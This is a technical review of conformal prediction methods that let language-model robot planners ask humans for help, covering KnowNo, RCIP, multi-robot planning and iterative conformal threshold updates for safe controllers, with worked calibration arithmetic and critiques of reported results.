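Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a robot arm that sorts toy food. Three items from a set of 28 lie on a table, and the arm has to put those that a simulated person likes on a blue plate and the others on a green one. The person prefers healthy food, but the prompt reveals the preference for only ten of the items. The target success rate was 75%. Calibration used 400 examples, which take about four hours to label. Because the guarantee is dataset-conditional with 99% confidence, the engineer has to calibrate for an error rate of about 20% to guarantee one of at most 25%.

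They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a method that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level. They tuned this level in simulation to give the same planning error as KnowNo, then ran 50 trials with each method. Plan success means that the planner's decisions were correct, and task success means that the arm also carried them out.

| Method | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Steps with help | Trials with help |
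|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |

The plan success rate of 76% is close to the target, but with only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The gain over the unaided model is clearer, since the person's answers nearly doubled plan success. The guarantee therefore describes the robot together with its helper, not the planner alone. The questions were also spread across most trials. If each trial involves three decisions, one per item, asking independently at 58% of steps would produce at least one question in 93% of trials, almost exactly the observed share.

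These help rates come from PaLM 2-L, a language model from 2023, and don't show how often a current model would have to ask for help. The coverage guarantee applies to any model once it is recalibrated. On one-step kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 was biased towards answer options D and E, but plan success still reached 87%. The robot asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with PaLM 2-L.

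Providers do not always disclose the letter probabilities, and a model's self-reported confidence is a poor substitute. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) tested a variant of KnowNo that used self-reported confidences to find the object in an image that a phrase refers to. The model assigned many objects confidences at or near zero, so a significant share of the candidates in the sets were effectively random.

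### What the helper and the robot have to get right

The comparison of the two runs assumed that the person always picks the correct option when the set contains it. A wrong answer makes the runs diverge even when the set contains the correct option, and α does not account for this. At the rates in the sorting test, the robot asks about 1.7 questions per trial, so if 2% of the answers were wrong, the failure rate could rise by up to 3.5 percentage points. Longer tasks involve more questions, so the same rate of wrong answers can cause more failures. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful help in their experiments and left human error to future work.

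The planner also needs a correct description of the scene. In the sorting test, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues changed the scenario distribution so that such items would not appear together. This helped keep the scene descriptions correct but narrowed the base distribution, so the guarantee does not cover a table with both items on it.

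Finally, task success depends on whether the robot can carry out the plan. In KnowNo's 50 sorting trials, the arm failed to pick and place an item only once, which accounts for the difference between 76% plan success and 74% task success. A mobile robot in an office kitchen carried out only about 86% of its actions successfully. Its plan success was 87%, above the target of 85%, but its task success was 76%.

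Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, call the assumption of perfect execution unrealistic and take the options from the low-level policy. The policy generates ten possible action sequences, and a world model, a network trained to predict what the robot will observe next, simulates the result of each. A vision-language model then describes each result in words and assigns it a confidence, with "none of the above" as an additional option. If this is the only option in the set, the robot asks the person to take over the controls, and the recorded corrections are used to improve the policy.

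Yuan and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences of two or three such decisions and recalibrate each time they improve the policy. Their theorem assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would do, so an error in the world model can undermine this guarantee much as a failed grasp undermines KnowNo's.

### When several actions are correct

Often more than one action is acceptable. For example, a robot asked for a soda can bring the Coke or the Sprite. In such cases, Ren and colleagues build the calibration sequence by choosing the correct option the model is most confident in at each step. Because a prediction set contains every option whose confidence is above a threshold, it contains this option whenever it contains any correct one. So if the set contains only one option and that option is correct, a robot that acts on it stays on the calibrated sequence.

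KnowNo's calibration sequences take the highest-ranked correct action at each step, but a person answering the robot's question may choose a different correct one. Suppose the robot has to fetch several drinks and the model ranks the Coke above the Sprite. If the person picks the Sprite, the Coke stays on the counter, whereas in the calibrated sequence the Coke would be gone and the Sprite would remain. The guarantee no longer applies from that point, even though nobody has made a mistake. Ren and colleagues avoid this by showing the options in order of confidence and asking the person to take the highest-ranked correct one. The choice among correct options makes no difference in a one-step task, but in a longer task the guarantee depends on people following a rule that may seem pointless to them.

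Another problem is that the model can guess when an instruction is ambiguous. In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenarios, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. The prediction set contained only the top drawer, which the person happened to mean. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have opened the wrong one without asking. The guarantee allows such errors because it holds on average over what people mean.

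Yuan and colleagues therefore require the set to contain all suitable options. They define sequence confidence as the model's lowest confidence in any correct option at any step. If the model gives the Coke 0.6 and the Sprite 0.25, KnowNo's calibration uses 0.6 for this step and theirs uses 0.25. This lowers the threshold, so the robot is more likely to ask instead of guessing. However, the stricter score does not solve the Sprite problem, because the calibration data still follow only one of the correct branches.

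They calibrated on 80 pairs of starting scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, and tested on 40 more with a target of 85%. Their method reached the target in simulation and on two real tasks, although with 40 test cases the result is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. In a task of putting a cup in one of two bins, clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15% over the same system without calibration.

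### Teams of robots

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) plans for a team of robots by having them choose actions one after another within each time step. Treating the team as a single robot would mean choosing among all combinations of their actions, about 5 × 10²¹ for 15 robots with 28 actions each. Each robot's language model receives the mission and all decisions so far, including those its teammates have just made for the current time step. N robots and H time steps thus produce one sequence of T = H × N decisions, and KnowNo's calibration applies to it unchanged. Because each prediction set belongs to one robot, the person can see which robot needs help.

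Wang and colleagues tested the planner on 110 household missions in a simulator, with teams of one to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the success rate was 94.6%, and the robots asked for help with 4.4% of decisions. With a 95% target, these figures were 96.6% and 8.1%. The robots asked for little help partly because the planner could solve between 83% and 95% of missions without any, depending on team size. With a weaker model, Llama 2-7b, they had to ask about 25% of decisions to meet the 90% target. Even a low rate adds up in a large team. Fifteen robots make 60 decisions in four time steps, so at 4.4% they would ask two or three questions per mission.

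A planner that chooses among all combinations is still feasible for two robots. With Llama 3-8b and a target of 90%, it asked for help 30% of the time and took 24 minutes per plan, compared with 8% and four minutes for the sequential planner.

The proof repeats KnowNo's. Wang and colleagues note that unfaithful help may cause a distribution shift, because the calibration sequences contain only correct decisions. Before asking a person for help, the robots can also choose again in a different order to try to reduce every set to a single action. Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee, since the calibration distribution already includes sequences with different orders. But calibration samples orders without regard to the result, whereas the robots keep an order because its sets turned out small. This selection can favour sets whose only action is wrong. The success rates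 above do not test for this effect, because they come from runs without reordering.

Other agents can also mislead language models. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models without peer influence, then exposed them to other agents that unanimously gave a wrong answer. Coverage on the same questions fell from 90% to 74%. In the sequential planner, a robot encounters a teammate's wrong decision only after the plan has already failed, so this effect does not lower the guaranteed success rate. It could lower the rate in a team that exchanges opinions before anyone decides, unless the calibration sequences contain the same exchanges.

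### Calibrating on the robot's own route

KnowNo's calibration sequences contain only correct actions. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) instead applies the worst-step score to routes that a navigation policy chooses for itself. A simulated agent follows written directions through a building, and at each viewpoint it either moves to another one or stops. The calibration data include the correct action at every viewpoint, whether or not the policy takes it. *ENCP* also adjusts the score so that prediction sets grow at steps where the policy is less confident.

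When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes with the correct action in every set was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In buildings the policies had not seen in training, this share exceeded the target in only one of six combinations of policy and data set. Coverage averaged over single steps still stayed above the target, because calibration on whole routes produces large sets. With a 90% target, the sets for the DUET policy averaged 6.7 actions and covered 96.5% of steps. A threshold calibrated on pooled single steps gave sets that averaged 2.6 actions and covered 85.4% of steps. Pooling may not be the only cause of that shortfall, since the new buildings also lower coverage.

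With this kind of calibration, help itself causes distribution shift, because a correct answer leads the agent away from the route it would have taken alone, whereas in KnowNo it keeps the robot on the calibrated sequence. Feliren and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover assisted routes. Help still greatly improved success in a simulation where the answers were always correct. DUET reached its goal in 71.2% of episodes without help. Success rose to 98.8% when it asked about every set with more than one action, at an ask rate of 68.7%, and to 91.1% when it asked only about sets with more than eight actions, at an ask rate of 32.3%.

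KnowNo's guarantee would also no longer hold if the robot asked only about large sets, because it would then choose from small sets by itself and α would no longer limit the failure rate. Nor would the guarantee hold if the robot consulted a source less reliable than a faithful person. *CovNav* (2026) uses prediction sets to decide when a robot searching for an object should switch from a quick answer to slower reasoning by a language model. The slower answer can also be wrong, so coverage of the sets alone does not guarantee that the robot will find the object.

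## RCIP and the probability of leaving the calibrated distribution

KnowNo's guarantee covers only task success, so what happens after a wrong action does not affect it. Other guarantees depend on the whole run. If an engineer also wants to limit how often the robot interrupts people, she has to count the questions it asks after a mistake, but her calibration data contain no such situations. She therefore needs to know how often the robot gets into them. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) defines leaving the calibrated distribution as an event and bounds its probability. Its method is called Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP).

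### Predicting intents instead of actions

In KnowNo, a language model rates possible actions, whereas in RCIP, a model rates the intents that a person might have, such as which of five hallways a driver will take. The list of intents is finite and fixed in advance, and a planner works out the robot's best action for each one. RCIP keeps the intents whose confidence reaches a threshold λ, and the prediction set consists of the best actions for those intents. Several intents can lead to the same action. For example, whether a person thinks of a bin as the one for vegetables or the one for produce, the robot puts the carrot in the same place, so it has no reason to ask.

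As in KnowNo, the robot acts alone when the set contains one action and asks a person for help when it contains several. But in RCIP the person answers by stating their intent, so the robot can take the best action for that intent even if that action was not in the set. If the set is empty, the robot stops and the task counts as failed.

Lidard and colleagues give the example of a carrot that a robot could put with the vegetables, the orange things or the toys. The model's confidences are 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08, and the person means the orange things. RCIP also has a temperature setting, which can make the confidences more even or less even without changing their order. In the example, it changes the two highest to 0.51 and 0.39. With a threshold of 0.38, both bins remain as options, so the robot asks. With the original confidences, only the vegetable bin would meet the same threshold, and the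 robot would put the carrot there without asking.

### Testing thousands of settings at once

The engineer has to choose the threshold and the temperature together. Lidard and colleagues consider 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures, or 10,000 combinations. With so many candidates, some unsuitable ones will look good on the calibration data by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a test of many hypotheses. For each combination, the hypothesis is that its risk, meaning its expected loss on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a limit α. The engineer may use the combination only if she can reject this hypothesis.

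She does so with a p-value, which bounds the probability of a calibration result at least this good if the risk were above the limit. For n calibration examples with an average loss of R̂, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is

p = min{ exp(−n·h(min(R̂, α), α)), e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) }

Here h(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1−a)·ln((1−a)/(1−b)), and Bin(n, α) is the number of losses in n independent trials, each of which produces a loss with probability α. Lidard and colleagues use n = 400 and δ = 0.01, where δ is the accepted chance of certifying an unsuitable combination. Suppose the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the optimal action, and the limit is 0.15. With 41 misses, p is 0.0094, which is below δ, but with 42 it rises to 0.0148, which is above δ. The engineer therefore needs an observed miscoverage of about 10% or less to guarantee a miscoverage of at most 15%. When every loss is 0 or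 1, she can drop the factor e and use the exact binomial probability, which allows up to 43 misses.

This calculation is for a single combination. For 10,000 combinations, the Bonferroni correction would divide δ by 10,000 and allow only 27 misses. Fixed-sequence testing keeps the limit at 41 misses however long the sequence is. The engineer orders the combinations before looking at the calibration data, for example from the lowest threshold upwards, because low thresholds keep more actions. She tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first that fails. She can certify an unsuitable combination only if the first unsuitable one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. She can also start at several points if she divides δ among them, as Lidard and colleagues do. Anyone who implements RCIP should take the formulas from *Learn then Test*, because the RCIP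 paper has a maximum where the inner minimum should be and omits the stopping rule.

With probability at least 1−δ, all certified combinations meet the limit at the same time, so the engineer can pick the one with the fewest questions. To limit several risks, she computes a p-value for each risk and uses the largest. Limits on miscoverage and on questions conflict. A low threshold produces large sets, which rarely miss the optimal action but often lead to a question. As Lidard and colleagues tightened both limits, the number of certified combinations fell to zero.

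For multi-step tasks, RCIP scores each sequence by its worst step and calibrates on runs in which every earlier action was correct, as in KnowNo. The recorded situations do not depend on the threshold, so the engineer can test all 10,000 combinations on the same 400 runs.

### A wrong action without a question

Lidard and colleagues say that a rollout leaves this base distribution when the optimal action is missing from the prediction set and the set has at most one member. The table lists the possible cases at a single step.

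| Actions in the set | Optimal action included? | What the robot does | Miscoverage? | OOD event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Carries it out | No | No |
| One | No | Carries out a wrong action | Yes | Yes |
| Several | Yes | Asks, then acts correctly | No | No |
| Several | No | Asks, then acts correctly | Yes | No |
| None | No | Stops | Yes | Yes |

Every OOD event is a case of miscoverage, so the probability of an OOD event is at most the miscoverage rate, which calibration limits to α₁. A miss does not take the robot out of the base distribution if the set has several members, because the robot then asks and learns the person's intent. For example, if the sets miss an optimal action in 15% of runs, and every miss leads to a question in a third of those runs, the robot leaves the base distribution in 10% of runs.

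The condition has to apply to each step separately. Suppose the robot's set contains two actions at the first step, so it asks which to take, and only one action, a wrong one, at the second. Together, the two sets allow two sequences, so a condition on the number of possible sequences would not catch the wrong action. With a separate condition for each step, the event occurs as soon as any step meets it, and α₁ still bounds the event's probability because it limits misses anywhere in the sequence.

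Lidard and colleagues justify the bound by calling the OOD event a union of two events, but their formula joins the two conditions with "and", which makes it an intersection. An intersection can't be more probable than either of its parts, whereas a union is at least as probable as each part. "Union" would be correct if they meant the two cases that make up the OOD event, a wrong single action and an empty set. The bound would still hold, because both cases are miscoverage.

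The RCIP paper also states that the robot takes a non-optimal action when the set is empty, but under the paper's rule the robot stops. A stopped robot doesn't enter unfamiliar states. Counting the stop as leaving the calibrated distribution makes sense when bounding task success, since the task has failed. But it makes a bound on questions looser than necessary, because a stopped robot asks no more of them.

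The set is empty whenever no action reaches the threshold. Lidard and colleagues overlook this in an example meant to show the benefit of temperature. They consider two scenarios with three intents each, and in the second the model assigns 0.33 to every intent. Changing the temperature lets the engineer raise the threshold to 0.35, which Lidard and colleagues say gives full coverage with a question in only one scenario. But no intent in the second scenario reaches 0.35, so the robot would stop. One remedy is to always keep the action with the highest confidence, which turns some stops into wrong actions. Another is to ask when the set is empty, which raises the help rate.

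An empty set can also be a deliberate signal that an input is unfamiliar. *Learn then Test* describes an image classifier that returns an empty set if a separate detector flags the image as unfamiliar, and otherwise always includes the top-ranked class. The method limits false alarms to 5% of familiar images and miscoverage on the remaining familiar images to 1%. The detector flagged more than 99% of the unfamiliar test images, but this rate was measured on one data set and is not guaranteed. In RCIP, by contrast, an empty set can arise in a familiar situation if the model's confidence is spread over several intents.

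### The cost for every other promise

The engineer can now limit other risks over the whole run, such as the probability that the robot asks at least one question. Let α_k be the limit for this event on the calibrated sequences, where all actions are correct. As with KnowNo, one can compare a real run with an imaginary run of the same scenario in which every action is correct. If no OOD event occurs, the two runs are identical, and the robot asks in one exactly when it asks in the other. After an OOD event, anything may happen. Every real run with a question therefore either has a question in its imaginary counterpart or contains an OOD event, so

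P(question in a real run) ≤ P(question in the imaginary run) + P(OOD event) ≤ α_k + α₁.

The two events don't need to be independent. Lidard and colleagues state the result for events that either occur or don't, but the same argument covers any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps at which the robot asks for help.

A corollary lets engineers start from the overall limit they want, α′_k, by calibrating at α_k = max(α′_k − α₁, 0). With α₁ = 0.15 and a desired help limit of 0.40, an engineer calibrates at 0.25. She needs a further margin because her calibration sample is finite. With 400 runs, δ = 0.01 and a single starting point, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value certifies only combinations with which the robot asks for help in at most 76 runs. She therefore has to observe a help rate of at most 19% to guarantee one of at most 40%.

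With a desired limit of 0.10, the formula gives a calibration level of zero. No finite sample can certify this, because 400 runs without a question do not rule out a small positive rate. Even if the robot never asked on the calibrated sequences, the bound for real runs would be 0 + 0.15, above the desired 0.10. The corollary therefore cannot guarantee any limit below α₁. Lidard and colleagues illustrate RCIP with a user who accepts failures in 20% of scenarios and wants to help in at most 10%. Both limits may be achievable in a one-step task, but the corollary cannot guarantee both for longer tasks.

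The engineer could lower α₁ to 0.05 and calibrate help at 0.05, but this would lower the threshold and make the robot ask more questions. She could also test the OOD event directly on the same recorded runs. If she can certify that it occurs in at most 4% of runs, she can meet a help limit of 0.10 by calibrating at 0.06, whatever the miscoverage rate.

How much she gains depends on how many misses lead to a question. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to groups of language-model agents, counts the cases in which the conformal step leaves a single wrong answer. After three rounds of debate, this happened in 2 of 4,158 cases with a nominal error rate of 5%, and in 8 with a rate of 10%. However, the count excludes another 586 cases in which all the agents agreed on a wrong answer, and these would correspond to a confidently mistaken robot.

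Better nonconformity scores can also reduce the number of questions. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score designed to produce fewer sets with more than one member at the same coverage. With such a score, however, a larger share of the robot's misses may be wrong single actions. The bound α₁ still holds, but the actual rate of OOD events could move closer to it.

### Recovery, severity and changes in the world

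The bound counts every run with an OOD event as violating every other limit too, but a car that has turned towards the wrong hallway may still turn back and finish without asking a question. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), on tracing failures in teams of language-model agents, uses the narrower concept of a decisive error, the earliest error from which the system can't recover. Counting only such errors would lower the rate, but someone would have to judge which errors are decisive, and RCIP's calibration runs contain no wrong actions to judge.

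The bound also does not account for how bad the unfamiliar states are. Adding α₁ is enough for any of its risks only because no loss exceeds 1. Suppose damage costs at most €10 on average on the calibrated sequences, but up to €5,000 after a wrong action. The same argument bounds the expected cost per run at €10 + 0.15 × €5,000 = €760, almost all of it from states that the engineer has never observed. If the cost has no maximum, the argument gives no bound.

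The argument measures the shift by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to any one event. For real and calibrated runs, this distance is at most α₁ because the two distributions differ only after an OOD event. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses this distance to bound the loss of coverage under a shift. The distance depends on how much probability has moved to other runs, not on whether those runs are harmless detours or collisions. The 2025 result applies to shifts from any source, including changed dynamics or starting conditions, but the user has to bound the distance. RCIP covers only shifts caused by the robot's own actions, so its calibration provides that bound.

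A change in the world, such as a new kind of driver, is a separate problem because it makes α₁ invalid even before the robot acts. *INSIGHT* (2025) studies when vision-language-action (VLA) models, which map camera images and an instruction to robot actions, should request help. It tests conformal methods separately with moved and unfamiliar objects, because conformal guarantees formally hold only when all the data share a distribution. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which studies robots that move among other agents, leaves distribution shift during deployment to future work.

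### What the hallway test showed

In Hallway Navigation, Lidard and colleagues' main simulation, a robot car and a car with a simulated human driver start at opposite ends of an area 16 metres long. They must swap sides through five parallel hallways, each too narrow for both cars. The driver picks a hallway at random without announcing it, and the robot predicts the choice ten times per run. Lidard and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios with a miscoverage limit of 15%. KnowNo had the same list of intents but could not adjust the temperature.

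| Method | Plan success | Step success | Plan help |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| KnowNo | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| No help | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0 |

If mistakes at different steps were independent, a step success of 0.94 would give a plan success of 0.94¹⁰, or about 0.54, and 0.98 would give about 0.82. The observed values of 0.59 and 0.86 are somewhat higher, which suggests that mistakes tend to cluster in the same runs. A model that misjudges a driver once may well do so again at the next step. Rounding could also explain the gap for RCIP, since 0.985¹⁰ is 0.86.

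The success rates of RCIP and KnowNo are similar by design, because Lidard and colleagues held the miscoverage rate fixed to compare the amount of help. The help figures, which suggest that RCIP needs less than half as much help as KnowNo, are hard to reconcile with the method. If the robot never asks for help in a run, it either takes the highest-confidence action at each step, as it would without help, or stops. Asking can therefore raise the success rate by at most the share of runs in which the robot asks.

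If RCIP's help rate is the share of runs in which the robot asks a question, some of the reported gains in success are too large. In the hallway test, success rose by 0.27, from 0.59 to 0.86, and the help rate was also 0.27, so every question would have had to rescue a run that was going to fail. With a better prediction model, success rose from 0.68 to 0.87 with a help rate of only 0.04. In Social Navigation, where a simulated robot moves around a house with a person, success rose from 0.61 to 0.86 with a help rate of 0.00. In a six-step sorting task, RCIP's help rate is 0.87 per run and 0.93 per step, although the share of runs with at least one question can't be smaller than the share of steps with one.

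The claimed reduction in help also differs between versions of the paper. The conference version gives 8–58% in its introduction, whereas another version gives 5–30% in its introduction and 8–87% in its conclusion. None of this affects the α_k + α₁ bound, which follows from the definitions, but it makes the 2024 experiments weak evidence for how many questions RCIP avoids. In any case, they provide little evidence about present-day prediction models.

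### Correct decisions that the robot fails to carry out

The OOD event includes wrong decisions but not failures of low-level control. If the robot chooses the right bin and drops the object on the way, it can end up in a state missing from the calibration data even though every prediction set contained the optimal action. Lidard and colleagues name this as the main limitation of RCIP.

RCIP's Bimanual Sorting task shows a gap between planning and execution. Two robot arms help a person put an object into one of five bins, and GPT-4V, a vision-language model, rates the person's possible intents. The person may accept more than one bin, so there are 31 possible intents, one for each non-empty selection from the five. RCIP matched its target plan success of 0.75, but its execution success was only 0.67. The execution figure comes from 30 trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Taken at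 face value, about one correct decision in nine failed in execution. This task has a single step. If a ten-step task had the same independent failure rate at each step, the robot would carry out all ten correct decisions in only about a third of runs.

The engineer could extend the bound by adding β, the probability of an execution failure at any point in the run, which gives α_k + α₁ + β. She would have to run the robot to estimate β, not just compare recorded predictions with correct answers. The bound would need a similar term for the probability that a person misstates their intent.

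### Calibrating on runs that include mistakes

An engineer who has to run the robot anyway can measure its failures directly. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a VLA policy that retrieves similar expert demonstrations before each action. A small network estimates how far the policy's next action is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, an expert chooses the action.

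RCIP calibrates by running the robot with every candidate threshold on every calibration task, from start to finish, and counting the failed runs. It then computes an exact binomial p-value for each threshold and applies the Bonferroni correction. A wrong action no longer takes the robot out of the base distribution, because the calibration runs include such actions and their consequences. If the robot recovers, the run counts as a success. The count also reflects failed grasps and poor expert advice, provided they are as frequent in calibration as in deployment.

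This takes many more runs because each threshold leads to different actions and therefore different situations, whereas in RCIP the recorded situations are the same for every threshold. Testing RCIP's 10,000 combinations on 400 scenarios would require four million runs. The order of the thresholds is also less informative, because a higher threshold lets the robot act alone more often at first but may take it to states where it has to ask more.

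Liu and colleagues tested three VLA models on the four parts of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, with a separately trained policy as the expert. The success rate reached its target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark part, and in the twelfth it was 78.9% against a target of 80%. For the model π₀-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0% when the expert chose 49% of the actions. Asking the expert equally often but at random gave only 65.5%, so the uncertainty estimate identifies steps where help matters. But a guarantee can hold without the robot being very useful. On the long tasks, π₀-FAST had a target of 40% and succeeded 42.7% of the time, with the expert choosing two thirds of the actions.

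Liu and colleagues guarantee a limit on the failure rate, then choose the certified threshold with the lowest help rate in calibration, but they don't guarantee that help rate. A second p-value, as in *Learn then Test*, could add a limit on the help rate. This limit would need no deduction for α₁, because the calibration runs already include the requests for help that follow a mistake. If the robot is good enough, the help limit could then be lower than the failure limit, which RCIP's corollary can't guarantee.

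The guarantee applies only to the policy that produced the runs. Liu and colleagues add the expert's corrections to the collection of demonstrations, which changes the robot's later actions even though the network stays the same. They therefore draw new calibration tasks and repeat the whole procedure after every update.

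## Retrained controllers and bounds on the shift they cause

Recalibrating after every update, as Liu and colleagues do, requires running the new policy to collect data, and no guarantee covers those runs. If an engineer knows the most an update can raise the robot's nonconformity scores, she can add that amount to the old threshold, and the sum is a valid threshold for the new policy from its first run.

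### A pedestrian who reacts to the plan

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, by Omid Mirzaeedodangeh and three colleagues, develops this idea for a car that plans its path near a pedestrian. A fixed model predicts where the pedestrian will walk. The score of a run is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any step, so the threshold is the radius of a tube around the predicted path. The planner searches for the plan that minimizes its objective while keeping the car a minimum distance from the tube. The plan is a fixed sequence of controls that the car repeats in every run until the next update.

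The engineer starts with a radius that is safe for the first plan, for example 2 m. She runs the car many times and finds that a much smaller radius would have been enough. But with a smaller radius, the planner sends the car closer to the pedestrian, who may then stray further from the predicted path than in any calibration run.

### Enlarging the threshold before the update

"Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction" (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of the same name for data that someone may alter within known limits. If no permitted alteration can raise a score by more than M, the threshold q + M covers the altered score whenever q covers the original one.

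Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues treat the change of plan as the alteration. They compare two runs, one under the car's old plan and one under its new plan, with the same pedestrian, the same intentions and the same random influences. The comparison requires a sensitivity β, which limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the plan. They measure this change by the largest difference between the old and new controls at any step, and M is β times that difference.

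Suppose the old runs give a threshold of 0.30 m, the sensitivity is 2 m per m/s, and the new plan changes the car's velocity by at most 0.05 m/s at any step. The new threshold is then 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.40 m.

In practice the engineer doesn't know the 0.05 in advance, because the new plan depends on the new threshold. She can search for the smallest radius that is large enough for the plan it leads to, which means running the planner for each candidate. A formula is faster if she also knows a limit L on how much the plan changes per metre of radius. With κ = βL, the new radius is

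- (q + κ·r) / (1 + κ) if the threshold q from the latest runs is at most the current radius r,
- (q − κ·r) / (1 − κ) if q is larger than r and κ is below 1.

In the example, suppose the current radius is 0.60 m and L is 0.25, so κ is 0.5. The first formula gives a new radius of (0.30 + 0.30)/1.5 = 0.40 m. This is 0.20 m smaller, so the plan changes by at most 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 m/s, as assumed. An engineer who reduced the radius directly to 0.30 m could change the plan by up to 0.075 m/s and might need a radius of 0.45 m.

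The theorem gives a dataset-conditional guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration runs, the car keeps its distance in at least a fraction 1−α of runs under the new plan, if the planner can find a plan for the enlarged radius. To obtain this confidence, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrate for an error rate of α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of calibration runs. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this rate is 6.1% for 1,000 runs and would be negative for fewer than 150.

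Each update relies only on the runs immediately before it, so one unlucky calibration does not undermine the later ones. But δ applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates with δ = 0.05, the allowed failure probabilities add up to 1, so the union bound no longer guarantees that all 20 thresholds are valid.

### When the radius settles

The process can stop when the radius equals the threshold that its own plan produces, because the plan then no longer changes and the threshold needs no enlargement. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius approaches such a fixed point if κ is below 1/3. They show that each update multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most 2κ/(1−κ), which is below 1 only under this condition. If sampling error never shifts the threshold by more than C, the radius ends up within C/(1−3κ) of the fixed point, which is 10C for κ = 0.3.

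The limit of 1/3 comes from updates that enlarge the radius. For updates that shrink it, the factor is 2κ/(1+κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. Without sampling error, the radius also never shrinks past the fixed point, so an engineer who starts with a generous radius and has very large samples can expect convergence for any κ below 1. With small samples, the radius may fall too low by chance, and the next update can then overshoot by a wide margin. At κ = 0.8, for example, the enlarging formula multiplies an error in the threshold by five.

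### What the simulations found

In the car–pedestrian study, the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, more strongly as the car gets closer, and the prediction model ignores this reaction. Each run has 50 steps, the target coverage is 90%, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collected 1,000 runs per update. With the enlarged threshold, the radius shrank from its conservative starting value to about 0.78 m, the plan improved on the planning objective, and coverage stayed at the target.

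With recalibration after each update but no enlargement, the share of pedestrians who stayed inside the tube fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered once the radius had stabilised. The share was also near zero with a radius of about 0.54 m that was calibrated once and then fixed. Leaving the tube removes the basis of the safety guarantee, though it does not mean a collision, since this pedestrian always moves away from the car.

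A second study put a quadcopter among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. No collisions occurred under any of the methods, including those without enlargement. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had been trained to avoid collisions.

The calibration in this second study does not support a joint 90% guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues computed a separate threshold for each of the five neighbours and used the largest, aiming to ensure safety for all of them at once. This covers each neighbour with the promised probability, but the five error rates of 10% can add up to 50%. For a joint guarantee, they would have had to calibrate on the largest deviation among the five neighbours in each run, just as sequence-level calibration uses the worst step. The measured coverage still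 stayed above 90%.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A fixed plan is of limited use to a robot that has to react to what happens. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, by the same four researchers, extends the method to controllers that choose each action from the current state. These controllers rely on control barrier functions (CBFs) and control Lyapunov functions (CLFs).

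A control barrier function (CBF) assigns each state a number h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For example, h might be the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. The controller may let h fall, but no faster than γh per second, where γ is a fixed rate. With γ = 0.5, h may fall by up to 1 m per second when it is 2 m, but only by 0.1 m per second when it is 0.2 m, so the robot slows as it approaches the boundary and never crosses it. At every moment, the controller takes the permitted action closest to the one it would otherwise take.

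A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is used for stability rather than safety. Its value V is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and the controller must make V fall by at least cV per second, where c is a fixed rate. V then shrinks exponentially and the system approaches the target.

Both conditions require a model of how the robot moves, and a learned model has errors. If the error never exceeds r during a run, the engineer can compensate by requiring each condition to hold under the model with a margin proportional to r. The nonconformity score is therefore the largest model error during a run. The margin creates the same loop as before, because it affects the controller, the controller determines which states the robot visits, and the model may be less accurate in those states.

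An error bound calibrated on the old controller's runs can fail on every run of the new one, as a constructed example shows. A robot is safe as long as its position x is not negative. The model predicts a velocity of u for the control u, but the true velocity is −(1+x)u, in the opposite direction. The old controller always applies u = −0.3, which moves the robot away from the boundary, so every run is safe. Over two seconds of these runs, the 90% quantile of the model error is about 1.34. With this margin and γ = 0.5, the barrier controller applies 1.34 − 0.5x whenever x is between 0 and 1. The model predicts that this control moves the robot away from the boundary, but it drives the robot across the boundary in every run, and the model error always exceeds 1.34.

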